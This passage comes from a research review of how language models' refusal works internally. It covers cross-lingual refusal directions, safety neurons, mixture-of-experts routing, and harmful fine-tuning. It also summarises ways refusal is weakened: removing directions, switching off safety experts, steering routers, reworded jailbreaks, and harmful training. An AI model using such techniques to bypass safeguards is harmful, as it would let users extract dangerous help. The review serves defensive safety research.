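The choice of layer may also be part of the problem. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, which works well for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (cosine about −0.01). The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20–25. Directions taken from those layers might work better.

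The English refusal direction still works on Bashkir and Tajik requests. Adding it cut compliance from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir, from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik, and from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian. Researchers can estimate the direction cleanly from English, where refusals are plentiful, and use it to supply the signal that a Tajik request failed to produce. The later parts of the model then turn this signal into a refusal more than half the time.

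These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. Some of the remaining compliance may come from requests that lost their meaning in translation.

### How much of the English signal survives?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote versions that fit local culture and ways of speaking. This avoids one weakness of the other studies, which used translated English requests.

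Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests separately in each language, then measured how much of the English difference it contained. They call this the retained component:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_{\ell})\,\frac{\lVert r_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

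It is 100% if the other language has exactly the same difference as English, and 0% if the two are at right angles. The results for the literal translations at layer 16 were:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The dot product of the English and Swahili differences is 4.73, compared with 17.32 for the English difference with itself. The cosine between the two differences is 0.46, which together with the 27% ratio means the Swahili difference points partly in the same direction as the English one and is about 59% as long.

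The local versions gave results similar to those of the literal ones, with 27.7% retained for Swahili in Llama. Within each language, the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Cultural phrasing therefore seems to explain little of the loss in these models, although it changed the result somewhat from layer to layer.

Oppong and colleagues describe this geometric evidence as correlational. They did not add or remove directions to see whether the models' answers changed. They did estimate how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. The geometry did not predict this rough measure of behaviour very well, since Hausa had some of the weakest retained signals but the highest figure, at 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% for each of the other three languages.

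Measuring only at layer 16 is another limitation, because Ivanova found that the match with English can peak at quite different depths in different languages. A low value at layer 16 therefore does not rule out a stronger match at another layer. Splitting words into many small tokens can also distort the activations. This is particularly likely in Amharic, because the models split its script this way.

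### Recognizing harm and refusing are different steps

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which builds on work by Zhao and colleagues, found separate signals for recognizing harm and refusing. In GPT-OSS, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along a harm direction. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was 0.16, so the two were nearly at right angles.

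The link between the harm signal and refusal varies by model. Causal tests showed that refusal depends on the harm signal in OLMo, while the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. In one of the remaining two models, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for the other was unclear.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested recognition and refusal separately in 23 languages, using the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

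The researchers computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages together and measured how often a random harmful request scored higher along it than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.50. The rate was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even for the worst. In several cases, the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even though they scored clearly higher than harmless ones.

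However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as the weak trigger explanation predicts. Aziz and colleagues then added the direction in increasing amounts to Qwen's activations. Refusal recovered in the low-resource languages, but reaching its peak took a larger amount than in the high-resource ones.

This is compatible with the tiny retained signals that Oppong and colleagues found, because a small signal can still distinguish the two kinds of request. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 points higher than harmless ones on average, and that the gap in another language is 1 point, or 10% of the English gap. If scores for each kind of request in that language have a standard deviation of half a point, a random harmful request will still outscore a random harmless one about 92% of the time. But if the model refuses only requests that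 score roughly as high as harmful English requests usually do, it will refuse almost none of the harmful requests in that language.

This cannot explain the negative values, which would put harmful requests on the wrong side. The studies used different questions and layers, and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages instead of one, which may have better captured what the languages have in common. A direct comparison on the same requests would show how much each difference matters.

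Models may also tell the two sets apart partly by subject, because the harmful requests used by Wang, Ivanova and Aziz come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Aziz and colleagues checked their classifiers on other harmful requests, including ones that Indonesian speakers wrote or edited. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests) of about 90%, while the best for Llama reached only 71%. The harmless requests in these checks were still translated Alpaca tasks.

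### When a stronger signal is not enough

Aziz and colleagues also built a correction that works while the model runs, without changing its weights. A small classifier uses the activations to predict whether a request is harmful. The correction adds the shared direction if the request is classified as harmful and removes that direction if not. They set the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages then rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. Refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

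The requests that still got through are more informative than the average:

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Flagged as harmful but still not refused | Missed by the classifier and not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 70.3% | 90.8% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen | 28.8% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama | 32.5% | 48.0% | 26.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma refused almost every request that the classifier flagged. The mechanism evidently works in these languages and mainly lacks a strong enough signal. Qwen and Llama still answered about a quarter of all harmful requests after the classifier had flagged them and the correction had added the direction.

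The worst case was Amharic in Qwen. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, but only 31.5% of all harmful requests were both flagged and refused. The push may have been too small, since Aziz and colleagues set its size using the high-resource languages. Or the path from the direction to a refusal may not work properly in Amharic, which would be closer to a missing mechanism.

Comprehension failure is also a serious possible explanation for uneven refusal across languages. Native speakers who examined outputs for Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 produced corrupted Amharic script and sometimes switched to Chinese or Japanese. A model with these problems may be unable to write a recognizable refusal, even if its refusal signal is strong.

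### Do languages share safety neurons?

A direction is a pattern across many neurons, so a model could use the same direction in two languages while different parts of the model produce it in each. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts. They are a different team from the one that ran the item response study.

Their "neurons" are single rows or columns of the weight matrices in the attention blocks, not the feed-forward neurons described earlier. They ranked these neurons by how much the model's output changed when they switched each one off. For every language and layer, they took the top 3% on harmful requests and discarded any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary tasks. They call the rest that language's safety neurons. Those that also appear in the English set are that language's shared safety neurons.

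They then switched off each set and measured attack success on translated harmful requests:

| Model and test set | All safety neurons off | Shared safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% → 41.5% (+25.9) | 18.1% → 27.6% (+9.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% → 52.4% (+32.6) | 22.1% → 34.0% (+11.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% → 67.0% (+36.8) | 34.3% → 40.7% (+6.3) |
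| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5% → 67.5% (+36.0) | 35.1% → 40.7% (+5.7) |

Switching off the same number of random neurons raised attack success by at most 2.8 points in the first comparison and 1.4 in the second. Both sets therefore contribute to safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the shared neurons are the bottleneck for safety outside English, and they use this claim to justify training those neurons specifically.

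The two columns are not directly comparable because the figures for all safety neurons average over seven languages including English, while those for the shared neurons exclude English. After the researchers switched off all of Qwen's safety neurons, the seven AdvBench-x rates added up to about 290. English's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the other six languages must have averaged between 32% and 48%, a rise of 14 to 30 points from their starting average of 18.1%.

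The 9.5-point rise from switching off the shared neurons is therefore between about a third and 70% of the full effect in Qwen. The same calculation gives only about 14–23% for Llama. If the shared neurons were the bottleneck, switching them off should do nearly as much damage as switching off the whole set, which is clearly not the case in Llama.

The shared set is also smaller by definition. If it contains a third of a language's safety neurons and switching it off causes a third of the damage, its neurons are no more important than the others. The shared neurons could still be unusually important individually, but comparing them with random neurons doesn't test that. A better control would switch off an equal number of safety neurons that the language does not share with English.

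Zhang and colleagues did not identify a single set of neurons shared by all the languages either. They compared each language only with English, and the overlap differed between languages. The neurons Thai shares with English may differ from those Bengali shares with English.

*Safety Kernel* (2026) used a stricter definition, keeping only neurons that ranked among the top safety neurons in every language of its discovery set. Switching off these shared neurons caused most of the damage that switching off the full sets did, even though most of the language-dependent neurons stayed on. This is better evidence for a compact shared mechanism than the results from Zhang and colleagues. The two studies may disagree partly because they chose their neurons differently.

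Models that process images as well as text show a similar mixture. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found moderate overlap between the safety neurons of different languages, and better transfer between similar languages. In the Qwen model it analysed, high-resource languages had more safety neurons than other languages in layers 25–35, but similar numbers in the early layers.

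### Weighing the explanations

The model probably doesn't use a completely separate refusal mechanism for each language. Intervening on the English refusal direction affects refusal in every language that Wang and Ivanova tested, including those in which the model seldom refuses. At least the last stage, from the refusal direction to the written refusal, appears to be largely shared.

Adding the refusal direction bypasses the link between recognizing harm and refusing, so that link could still be missing. Raising only the harm signal in a Tajik request would test whether it is. The harm and refusal signals are nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS, which suggests that this experiment is possible in at least some models.

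The weak-trigger explanation fits the broadest range of results. It explains why harmful requests in low-resource languages score lower, why a larger push restores refusal, and why directions taken from languages with reliable refusal work in almost every language. The evidence is strongest for Gemma. It would be stronger with a control that applied an equally large push to harmless requests in the same languages. The correction that Aziz and colleagues tested does not provide this control, because it adds the direction only to requests that its classifier flags.

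Comprehension failure probably contributes a good deal in the languages that a model handles worst. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. But Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had understood that request well enough to help.

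The relative importance of these causes therefore seems to depend on both the language and the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the refusal mechanism seems to work in Belarusian but to be triggered only weakly, while Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B may have all three problems. Separating the causes would require testing only requests whose meaning the model can explain correctly, which none of the four multilingual studies of directions did.

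Models that are least safe in English are hard to explain if refusal always depends on a signal that is strongest in English. Grok, for example, gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Bengali. It might still have one refusal direction for all languages, with English-language helpfulness training counteracting it. Testing this would require access to Grok's activations, because researchers cannot remove or add a direction through an ordinary chat interface.

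## Does safety training change the experts that handle harmful requests?

Most of the models in the refusal-direction experiments are dense, so they can't show rerouting. Liang and colleagues looked for it in three mixture-of-experts models: OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. They developed a training method that directly changes the experts behind unsafe answers and compared it with ordinary training, which updates all the weights.

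### How the method chooses and retrains experts

Liang and colleagues paired plain harmful requests with reworded versions of the same requests. Each rewording used obfuscated text, fictional framing or persuasion. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the reworded one.

For each expert $e$ in layer $l$, they then compared how often it ran on the two versions:

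$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{expert runs} \mid \text{reworded, answered}) - P(\text{expert runs} \mid \text{plain, refused})$$

An expert that runs on 30% of the reworded text and 10% of the plain text scores 0.20. Both versions ask for the same thing, so the topic alone shouldn't produce a high score. But they also differ in style and length, so an expert that specializes in unusual text could score highly even if it has nothing to do with safety.

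The method then alternates between two steps for three rounds. In the first step, it freezes the routers and trains only the highest-scoring experts to refuse the reworded requests. Freezing the routers prevents rerouting. In the second step, it freezes the experts and trains the routers so that reworded requests get the same average routing as plain ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(\bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{reworded}}\big)$$

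Here $\bar p^{\,(l)}$ is the list of average router probabilities in layer $l$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two lists match. Liang and colleagues added this step because the first one misses some unsafe experts, and a harmful request reworded in an unfamiliar way could still reach them. Retraining experts also changes the hidden states that later routers receive, which can send harmless requests to experts newly trained to refuse.

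Retraining ("repairing") the experts on data that included all three kinds of rewording raised the share of harmless answers to reworded requests from 10–47% to 98–100% in OLMoE and from 4–9% to 100% in Qwen. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter, rating 93–96% of the repaired OLMoE's answers harmless. Over-refusal also rose, from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen.

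### Restoring the original routing

The main test separates routing from the rest of the model. Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used in each layer while reading a reworded request. They then forced the trained models to use the same experts while reading it, but let them route freely while writing the answer. The table shows the share of harmless answers:

| Kind of rewording | Original model | Ordinary training: new routing → original routing | Repaired experts: new routing → original routing |
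|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated text | 47% | 99% → 61% | 100% → 94% |
| Fictional framing | 10% | 100% → 54% | 100% → 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% → 55% | 100% → 96% |

With the original routing, the ordinarily trained models lost half to three-quarters of their gains from training, while the repaired models lost 4–11%. In the same test, an ordinarily trained Mixtral's share of harmless answers fell by about 40 percentage points.

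So the ordinarily trained models were safe partly because of their new routing. Rerouting could explain this result, but so could a mismatch between the old routing and the newly trained experts. During ordinary training, routers and experts change together, and each expert adapts to the tokens it receives. Restoring the old routing then sends some tokens to experts that have adapted to different tokens.

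This problem was much milder in the repaired model, because its routing had barely changed. On reworded requests, its routing diverged from the original by 0.004–0.006, compared with 0.022–0.054 after ordinary training. For two experts that originally shared the tokens equally, a divergence of 0.006 is roughly a shift to 56–44, and 0.033 is roughly a shift to 62–38. By this measure, restoring the original routing therefore disturbed the ordinarily trained model five to nine times as much as the repaired one.

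A fair comparison would disturb the repaired model's routing by the same amount, but Liang and colleagues did not report such a control. Still, a model that had merely broken down would probably write muddled text, whereas these models more often wrote answers that the judge counted as harmful, so a mismatch is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Ordinary training also appears to have done more than reroute requests. With the original routing restored, 54–61% of the trained model's answers were still harmless, compared with 10–24% in the original model for fictional framing and persuasion. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training partly repaired the experts. Changes to the attention weights could also explain some of the remaining safety, as could the new routing, which the model still used while writing its answer.

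After ordinary training, reworded requests also reached the unsafe experts only 15–18% less often than before, so the model was still far from bypassing them. However, a few routing changes at important tokens could have a large effect.

### How representative was the ordinary training?

The ordinarily trained versions of OLMoE were not very useful. They refused 72–100% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test, compared with 17% for the original. One of them scored close to zero on general knowledge and school mathematics, probably because it refused those questions too.

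Liang and colleagues studied the effect of an extra round of training that taught OLMoE to refuse almost everything, after the model had already been through its developers' safety training. Developers normally mix helpful answers into safety training to prevent this, and they start earlier in the model's training. Their balanced safety training might change the experts more and the routing less, or the reverse.

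Running the restoration test on harmless requests would help show whether training redirected harmful requests in particular. If restoring the old routing also made the model answer harmless requests it had started refusing, then training had probably moved all kinds of requests towards experts that produce refusals.

A more direct test would reverse the experiment and impose the new routing on the original experts. If training had only sent requests to experts that already refused, this should make the original model safe. The closest test in the study is a version of the method that trained only the routers, to give reworded requests the average routing of refused plain ones. Compared with the original OLMoE, the share of harmless answers fell from 47% to 18% for obfuscated text and from 10% to 8% for fictional framing.

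Average routing can match even when individual tokens take the wrong path, so this result doesn't rule out rerouting. But it suggests that copying the routing of a refused request is not enough to produce a refusal. The safest conclusion is that ordinary training made interdependent changes to the routing and the weights. There is weaker evidence that it changed the routing while leaving the unsafe experts unchanged.

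### Did the method find the right experts?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the repaired experts account for the improvement. When they restored the selected experts' original weights in the repaired OLMoE, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

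The first result is less impressive than it looks because the method trains only the selected experts and the routers. Restoring those experts' old weights therefore undoes most of the training, while restoring a random set undoes little, since most of the experts in it never changed. A better control would restore random sets of experts that the method had trained.

In a more informative test, copying the repaired experts into the original model, without any router training, recovered 64 of the 90 points gained. The method therefore works mainly by changing experts, as Liang and colleagues intended. The test doesn't show whether those experts caused the unsafe answers, because a developer might be able to teach refusal to experts that played no part in producing them.

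Another of their experiments suggests this. Training random experts instead of the selected ones made the models just as safe on the kind of rewording used in training, and usually much safer on the other kinds. But over-refusal reached 34–93%, depending on the model and the rewording.

Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of training that changes routing without fixing the responsible experts. A simpler explanation is that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse, which would fit evidence that a dense model can contain several overlapping refusal circuits. If so, choosing experts carefully matters mainly for keeping the model useful.

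The selected experts were also oddly concentrated in the early layers. In OLMoE, 86–96% of them were in the first four of its 16 layers, and none were beyond the first six. The method selected 128 experts for each batch of training examples, and 234–265 different experts over the whole of training. The first four layers contain only 256 experts, so the method must have selected between 79% and 99% of them at some point. This looks more like retraining the feed-forward blocks at the start of the model than repairing a few dangerous experts.

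When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before choosing the top 128 experts, those experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. Experts in early layers had stood out because their scores varied so much from batch to batch. Early layers also tend to respond to the form of a text, so these scores may partly reflect the style of each batch.

However, a different method, integrated gradients, selected many of the same experts. It estimates how much each expert contributes to the model's output by following gradients back through the network. The overlap between the two selections (the experts in both divided by the experts in either) was 0.58–0.66, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. Training the experts chosen by integrated gradients worked about equally well. So the selection isn't arbitrary, even if it is broader than the word "repair" suggests.

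### Safety rarely spread to other rewordings

If unsafe answers to different rewordings came from the same experts, then repairing them for one kind should help with the others. Liang and colleagues report consistent improvements of this sort, but their own figures are much less encouraging. The table shows the share of harmless answers after training on the rewording in the second column:

| Model | Trained on | Obfuscated text | Fictional framing | Persuasion |
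|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Nothing further | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| OLMoE | Obfuscated text | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| OLMoE | Fictional framing | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| OLMoE | Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen | Nothing further | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Qwen | Obfuscated text | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Qwen | Fictional framing | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Qwen | Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |

The training and test rewordings differ in 12 cases. Safety rose by more than 45 points in two of them, rose by 2–10 points in four, and fell in the other six. After training on persuasion, Qwen gave harmless answers to none of the obfuscated requests and only 6% of those with fictional framing.

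Liang and colleagues attribute the transfer they found to the similar selections of experts that the three kinds of rewording lead to, with overlaps of 0.31–0.38 compared with 0.07 by chance. But the chance figure assumes that the experts could come from any layer. Two random sets of 128 experts from the first four layers alone would share 64 on average, out of 192 in the two sets combined, an overlap of 0.33. If the selections came almost entirely from those layers, that could explain much of the similarity.

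Safety training transferred far better to new requests. After training on all three rewordings, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 87–99% of requests from a separate collection, StrongREJECT, reworded in the same three ways. The model had apparently learned to refuse in a way that carried over to new content but not to new forms of a request. Safety training may therefore also transfer poorly to other languages, code and encodings, which change a request's form too.

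### Other ways to locate safety experts

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that run often on plain harmful requests but less often on reworded ones. Because such rankings vary with the choice of prompts, it repeated the ranking on several random samples and kept only experts that came near the top every time. It then prevented the routers from choosing these experts and counted refusals of plain harmful requests:

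| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The 12 experts in Qwen3 have a disproportionate effect, since they are just 0.2% of the total. But the model still refused more than 70% of harmful requests without them, so most refusals don't depend on them. The test also lacks a control with random experts that are activated equally often. The closest is a run without the repeated sampling, which picked 15 experts in Qwen3 and lowered refusals by only 7 points.

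*SAFEx* also reports a second group of experts that recognize harmful content. These experts ran often on both plain and reworded harmful requests, and simple classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts better when given these experts' outputs than when given those of random nearby experts. However, the selection rule doesn't exclude experts that also run often on harmless text, so some of the group may be general-purpose experts whose outputs contain information about many features of the text, including whether it is harmful.

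*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) paired each harmful request with a refusal and with an unsafe answer, and compared which experts ran on the two replies. It then raised the router's scores for experts associated with refusals and lowered them for experts associated with unsafe answers, without any training. The share of safe answers rose from 66% to 80% for Mixtral on one set of requests, and from 7% to 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a set of reworded requests. In a control test, the six models still answered all 100 harmless requests.

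Pushing the routers the other way reduced safe answers by up to 41 points. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves some unsafe paths through the model, which supports the general idea behind rerouting. But they didn't compare the experts before and after safety training, so they can't show that it left any particular expert unchanged. Some of the experts they found may specialize in apologetic wording, since the refusals were stock sentences. In tests by Liang and colleagues, steering added only 2–4 points for each kind of rewording.

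Fayyaz and colleagues found their safety experts mainly in the middle layers, whereas Liang and colleagues mostly selected experts in early layers. But Liang and colleagues compared two wordings of a request, which should affect early layers most, while Fayyaz and colleagues compared two replies to the same request, which is closer to the decision to refuse.

Other studies, including *RASET* (2026), also report that refusal can depend on a small number of experts.

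### A more diffuse picture in Mixtral

A small study found much less separation. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared how often Mixtral used each of its 256 experts on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. He classed 216 of them as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. Using a second measure, based on how strongly the router's weights for each expert affected the loss, he classed 245 as shared.

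These counts depend on thresholds that Siddiky chose by inspecting the data. An expert counted as shared if its fraction of the routing in its layer differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups. Each layer has eight experts, so the average fraction is 12.5%. An expert at that average could be used a third more often on harmful prompts and still count as shared. Twenty prompts are also too few to detect rarer patterns.

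Siddiky then switched off the five experts most strongly associated with harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 when the experts were chosen by usage, and from 34 to 22 when they were chosen by the gradient measure. The starting figures differ by 10 even though both come from the unmodified model, so variation between runs was about as large as the effects.

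The individual answers are more informative. With the usage-based choice of experts, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With the gradient-based choice, 15 changed to compliance and 3 to refusal, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gradient-based choice, at least, probably included experts that affect refusal, though Siddiky did not test random experts for comparison.

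Siddiky concludes that safety in Mixtral is subtle and distributed. This contradicts *SAFEx* less than it seems to, because most refusals remained in both studies. *SAFEx* removed 28% of Mixtral's refusals by switching off two experts, while Siddiky removed 42% and 35% by switching off five.

Lists of frequently used experts may not capture the whole mechanism. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that differences in routing poorly predicted which experts' outputs contained the refusal signal, although GPT-OSS-20B was a partial exception. Part of the signal lay outside the experts, possibly in the attention blocks, and this part seemed to grow when the model was given written safety instructions.

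They also found that the four experts GPT-OSS chose for a token together received only about 15% of the router's total probability, barely above the 12.5% they would get if it were spread evenly across all experts. When the choice is that close, two requests may use different experts even though the model treats them in much the same way.

### Later training can shift routing again

After safety training, companies often train a model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that this further training changes which experts process harmful requests. The change occurred even when the data consisted of ordinary instructions, and was larger when the data included harmful examples.

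In three models, the change in routing correlated strongly with the share of unsafe answers. Both grew during training, so they would have correlated even if neither caused the other. To test for a causal link, Kim and colleagues penalized changes in the routing of 100 harmful requests during the further training, using the same kind of divergence as Liang and colleagues. In OLMoE, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 62% to 5% after training on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in.

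The result held across eight models with up to 141 billion parameters. After further training with harmful examples, 37–84% of answers were unsafe without the penalty, compared with 0–17% with it. The penalty added about 2% to the training time.

This is good evidence that preserving routing helps preserve safety, but the penalty may protect more than routing. A router chooses experts from the hidden state, so its choices can stay the same only if the relevant parts of the hidden state do too. The penalty could therefore work by preserving the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, which attention and later layers also use.

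The method also protects only the safety that the model already has. When Liang and colleagues applied it to reworded requests that the original models usually answered, the share of harmless answers rose by just 4–8 points.

### Are the unrepaired experts the ones used for other languages?

None of these studies tested whether the experts that safety training misses are the ones a model uses for a particular language or subject. The three kinds of rewording change a request's style, so they don't show what happens when its language changes. A model might send obfuscated English requests to different experts and still refuse harmful requests in Swahili. Or safety training might thoroughly fix the experts used for English, and the model might still comply in Swahili because the request never activates its internal signal for harm.

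The disagreement about layers matters because routing differs least between languages in the middle layers. If refusal depends mainly on middle-layer experts, as Fayyaz and colleagues found, English training probably reaches many of the experts that refusal depends on in other languages. If it depends on early experts, as the selections by Liang and colleagues suggest, a language with its own early experts could easily fail to benefit from that training.

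Researchers could test this with a model whose weights are available from before and after safety training in English. They could measure how much each expert changed and check whether harmful requests in poorly protected languages depend on the experts that changed least. To show a causal link, they would also need to train those experts and see whether refusals recover more in those languages than in others. Copying the trained versions of other experts would not be enough.

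Model size is another gap. Liang and colleagues ran the restoration test on models with up to 47 billion parameters and left much larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, for future work. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) studied refusal in a model with 320 billion parameters, but it examined which weights produce the refusal signal, not whether safety training rerouted harmful requests or changed the experts that process them.

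## Does safety learned in conversation carry over to code and tool use?

When a user asks for code or an action, the output changes along with the request, from an answer in words to a program or a command. People often merge three separate questions about safety in this setting: does the model refuse to write malicious code, is the ordinary code it writes secure, and does it behave well when it acts through tools? A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

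### Refusing malicious requests and writing secure code

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, tested refusal and code security on the same models. They scored responses to 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. They also ran automatic analysers on code that the models wrote for tasks prone to security flaws, including conversations that university teams had designed to draw out bad code:

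| Model | Safe responses to cyberattack requests | Secure code, CodeLMSec tasks | Secure code, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 98.3% | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.1% | 77.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.8% | 57.8% | 44.2% |
| o4-mini | 99.6% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| PurpCode-32B | 99.2% | 94.8% | 77.6% |

All six models responded safely to nearly every request for help with an attack, yet much of their code had security flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest on the attack requests but second from the bottom on CodeLMSec. The results can differ this way because a request for an ordinary program contains nothing to refuse. The model has to know that one way of loading a file is dangerous and another is safe, and a refusal mechanism can't supply that knowledge. Flaws are less common in everyday use than on these tasks. On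 589 harmless coding requests that didn't focus on security, the five comparison models gave a secure answer without refusing 85–88% of the time.

PurpCode-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Liu and colleagues trained to reason about security rules. In the first stage, the model reasoned in writing through the rules relevant to each request, and the researchers trained it only on the examples whose final answers passed automatic checks. The second stage was reward-based training, with checks for whether the model wrote secure code, helped with attacks, wrote working programs or refused harmless requests. In this stage, the model learned to refuse secure-coding tasks, because an analyser finds no flaws in an answer without code. Liu and colleagues therefore gave refusals on these tasks only 0.8 of the full reward.

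They also compared the method with two earlier ones, SafeCoder and ProSec, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Measure | Starting model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Code that is both correct and secure (CWEval) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Safe responses to cyberattack requests | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
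| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 96.8% |

SafeCoder's model answered fewer than a quarter of harmless requests, so its high security score is less impressive than it looks. PurpCode avoided this problem, but it gained only 4 points on CWEval, which requires code to work as well as be secure. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which would fit a test of 25 tasks, so the gain may be a single task. ProSec made code somewhat more secure but also made the model more willing to help with attacks, another sign that writing secure code and refusing to help with attacks are separate kinds of safety.

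PurpCode's security training focused on Python, but the 32B model's code also became more secure in C, Java, PHP and Rust. This suggests that security knowledge is partly shared between programming languages, although Liu and colleagues examined only the model's behaviour and not its internals.

### Harmful training in other subjects weakens refusal of malicious code

Training a code model on harmful examples about general subjects can make it comply with most malicious-code requests, which suggests that refusing them doesn't depend on parts used only for code. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three sets of harmful examples, two about code and one about general subjects. The general set raised attack success on three collections of malicious-code requests from 8%, 26% and 31% to 98%, 97% and 92%. On every collection,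 it did more damage than either code set. The comparison covered only one model, and the subjects may not have been fully separate, because general harmful examples often include some about hacking.

The general set was about as damaging in four other models. Across all five, average attack success rose from 52% to 95%, so these small models already complied with about half of the malicious-code requests at the start. Liu and colleagues found near-perfect safety on cyberattack requests, but they used different models, requests and judges.

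Tian and colleagues then found that simple classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations of three of the models after the harmful training. In the late layers, the classifiers scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, even though the models now complied with 97–98% of one set of malicious requests. The models are therefore unlikely to have complied because they failed to understand the requests.

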